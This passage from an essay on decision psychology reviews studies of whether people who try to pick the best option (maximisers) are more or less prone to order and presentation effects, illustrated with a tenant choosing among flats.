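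High scorers did slightly worse on the six tests overall, with a correlation of −0.19. The relationship shrank by about two fifths when Parker and colleagues took account of other decision-making styles, age, sex, education and social position. High scorers were also significantly worse at judging how much they knew, and less consistent in their estimates of risk. These relationships are weak and don't show that trying to maximise makes people decide badly. Parker and colleagues point out that people who have had bad experiences may try to maximise in the hope of doing better.

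Other studies are more favourable to high scorers. *Who are Maximizers* (2016) reports that they have better numerical skills and think more about the future. Parker and colleagues themselves cite a study by Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz in which self-described maximisers leaving college found jobs with 20 per cent higher starting salaries but were less satisfied. A graduate can get a higher salary by applying for more jobs, even if the order in which she hears about them affects which offer she accepts.

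### Do high scorers have steadier rankings?

Preferring to keep what one already has resembles giving a bonus to the current favourite, which is enough to make order matter even when a person compares every option. *Maximizers* examines how and when self-described maximisers show more of this *status quo bias* than satisficers. It also finds that maximisers are more likely to judge an option by how easily they can take in information about it. A tenant who did this might prefer one flat to another because its description was clearer, even if both descriptions gave the same facts.

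High scorers may also change their minds more after choosing. *Vulnerable maximizers* (2017) reports that they lower their opinion of the chosen option more than others when they hear bad news about it, mainly because they find decisions difficult. This needn't be a mistake, since bad news is a reason to think less of a flat. But a tenant who reacts strongly to each new report could be more affected by which one she hears last.

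Some choices that look unstable may reflect a preference about other people. Weaver, Daniloski and colleagues, in *The role of social comparison for maximizers and satisficers* (2015), found that maximisers care about how they do relative to others as well as in absolute terms. This remained true when the researchers made the trade-off between the two obvious, which suggests that people knew what they were giving up. A tenant who wants a better flat than her sister's can have a stable ranking if each outcome includes the sister's flat. Her choice may change when her sister moves, but it doesn't have to change with the order of viewings.

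Cheek and Schwartz also cite a 2015 study by Lin in which maximisers, unlike satisficers, chose differently depending on whether their decisions were public. In Simonson's experiments, decoys had more influence on students who expected to justify their choices to the class. Maximisers might therefore be especially influenced by decoys when their choices are public, although Lin's result doesn't establish this.

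### Small choices before large ones

The order in which people make decisions can affect how hard they try to find the best option. *The Effect of Ordering Decisions by Choice-Set Size on Consumer Search* (Levav, Reinholtz and Lin, 2012) reports five studies in which people made a series of choices from sets of different sizes. People searched more deeply, sampling more options and taking longer to decide, when the sets went from small to large than when they went from large to small.

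Levav and colleagues explain this by a change of mindset. A small set is easy to search completely, so people who start with one look for the best option and keep doing so as the sets grow. People who start with a large set look for something good enough, according to *How does the order of choices affect consumer decisions* (2012), a press release about the research. Those who started small also reported a stronger desire to maximise and less satisfaction with their decisions, and they kept searching for the best option in later, unrelated tasks.

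Suppose the tenant has to shortlist one flat at each of two agencies. The smaller agency has three flats. The larger always shows its six flats in the same order, and they are worth 7, 5, 8, 6, 9 and 4 to her. If she visits the smaller agency first, she compares all three of its flats, then compares all six at the larger agency and shortlists the one worth 9. If she starts at the larger agency, six flats seem too many to compare, so she shortlists the first flat worth at least 6, which is the one worth 7.

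Her ranking of the flats is the same in both cases, and so is the list at the larger agency. Only the order of the visits has changed, and it affects her choice by changing her rule for choosing. Stopping early in a large set can be sensible if each viewing takes effort. Using a different rule for the same six flats because of where she went first is harder to justify, since the effort of viewing them and the benefit of finding a better one haven't changed.

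The results also cast some doubt on whether maximising is a fixed trait. In *The maximizing mindset* (2014), Ma and Roese likewise treat it as a state of mind that a situation can produce. They found that people in this state felt more regret and were more likely to return or switch products, but only when they learned that they had not got the best. So the same person might search like a satisficer at one time and like a maximiser at another. Searching more is only one part of maximising, though, and someone who samples every option can still favour the one she sampled first.

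### One at a time or all together

Mogilner, Shiv and Iyengar (2013), in *Eternal Quest for the Best*, tested whether people are happier with a choice when they see the options together. In one experiment, 129 people from Stanford's business school tasted four Italian red wines and chose a free bottle. One group had all four glasses in front of them. A second group tasted the wines one at a time and could choose any of them at the end. A third group tasted them one at a time but had to accept or reject each wine for good before tasting the next.

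As people were leaving, the researchers gave them an unexpected chance to switch to another of the four wines or to a fifth they could not taste. The table shows what they did. It also shows their ratings, from 1 to 7, of how much they had hoped for a better option and how much regret they had felt while choosing.

| How people tasted the wines | Kept their choice | Switched to the untasted wine | Hope | Regret |
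|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 84% | 16% | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| One at a time, could go back | 65% | 35% | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| One at a time, could not go back | 40% | 50% | 5.5 | 3.2 |

Regret at losing an earlier wine can explain only part of this pattern. People who could go back felt no more regret than those who tasted the wines together, but they still switched more often. Mogilner and colleagues think that seeing options one at a time leads people to hope a better one is still to come, which makes them less attached to what they choose.

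An experiment with 87 people and five chocolates supports this explanation. Everyone read the same five descriptions before choosing, either together or one at a time. After tasting the chocolate they picked, they could change which kind they would receive if they won a box in a lottery. Among people who had to remember a two-digit number meanwhile, 75 per cent of those who had seen the descriptions together kept their original choice, compared with 26 per cent of those who had seen them one at a time. Among people who had to remember ten digits, about 70 per cent of both groups kept it. Remembering ten digits apparently left people too little attention to imagine a better chocolate.

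The comparison here is between two ways of showing the options, not two orders, so this is not an order effect in the strict sense. But it shows how presentation can change the expectations on which a maximiser bases her choice. With only two digits to remember, people who had seen the chocolates one at a time expected an unknown chocolate to taste better than their own, on average, while those who had seen them together expected it to taste worse. Someone who switched because she expected to like the unknown chocolate more was doing what a maximiser would do, but the presentation had influenced her expectation.

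Mogilner and colleagues found no significant difference between the options people originally chose under the two presentations. This doesn't rule out order effects, because the researchers varied the order of the chocolates and wines from person to person. Even if everyone in the one-at-a-time group had picked the last option, people would have chosen each chocolate or wine about equally often. To detect an effect of order, we would need to know how often people chose each position. The groups were also small, with about 20 people in each condition of the first chocolate experiment.

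The researchers left it to future studies to test whether self-described maximisers are more inclined to hope for a better option. One reason to expect this is that one of the 13 statements on the 2002 scale describes imagining all the other possibilities, even those that aren't present. High scorers may therefore hope for a better option however the options are presented, while other people do so mainly when they see options one at a time.

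If so, the way options are presented might make less difference to high scorers without protecting them. In another chocolate experiment, with 198 people, Mogilner and colleagues first asked some participants to write about a time when they had felt hope. Among those who skipped this exercise, 54 per cent of people who saw the options together kept their choice, compared with 29 per cent of those who saw them one at a time. Among those who did it, the figures were 42 and 32 per cent, which did not differ significantly. The gap narrowed mainly because fewer of the people who saw the options together kept their choice.

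### What a direct test would have to separate

None of these studies directly tests whether people with high maximising scores show smaller order effects. The closest ones concern related biases, such as framing and status quo bias. Mao (2016), in *When one desires too much of a good thing*, studied maximising tendencies and the compromise effect, but that effect depends on which options are offered, not on their order.

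A direct test would give high and low scorers the same options in different orders. It would also have to record which options each person examined, which she remembered, and whether her preference between any two depended on which came first. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell a person with a steady ranking from one who had only searched longer. They would need separate scores for search, difficulty and standards, because people like Anna and Ruth would cancel each other out in a comparison of total scores.

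Researchers could also measure how much people search by observing their behaviour. *Maximizers Abandon More Before Decisions, Regret More After Decisions* (2025) uses shopping records from Taobao, a large Chinese online marketplace, to measure how far people follow a maximising strategy. Records like these could help test for order effects if they showed where each product appeared on the screen. The shop would have to randomise the positions, because otherwise the products higher up might simply be better.

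More searching might change the direction of an order effect without making it smaller. In the wine experiment by Mantonakis and colleagues, tasters favoured the first glass, but only the more knowledgeable ones also favoured the last, perhaps because they kept comparing wines after the others stopped. If high scorers are equally persistent, they may also favour late options.

Wanting the best could even make order matter more when people can't return to options they have rejected. Suppose a tenant values three flats at 7, 9 and 4. If she will settle only for a 10, she ends up with whichever flat comes last. If she is content with a 9, she gets the 9 in all six possible orders, because she refuses any flat that comes before it.
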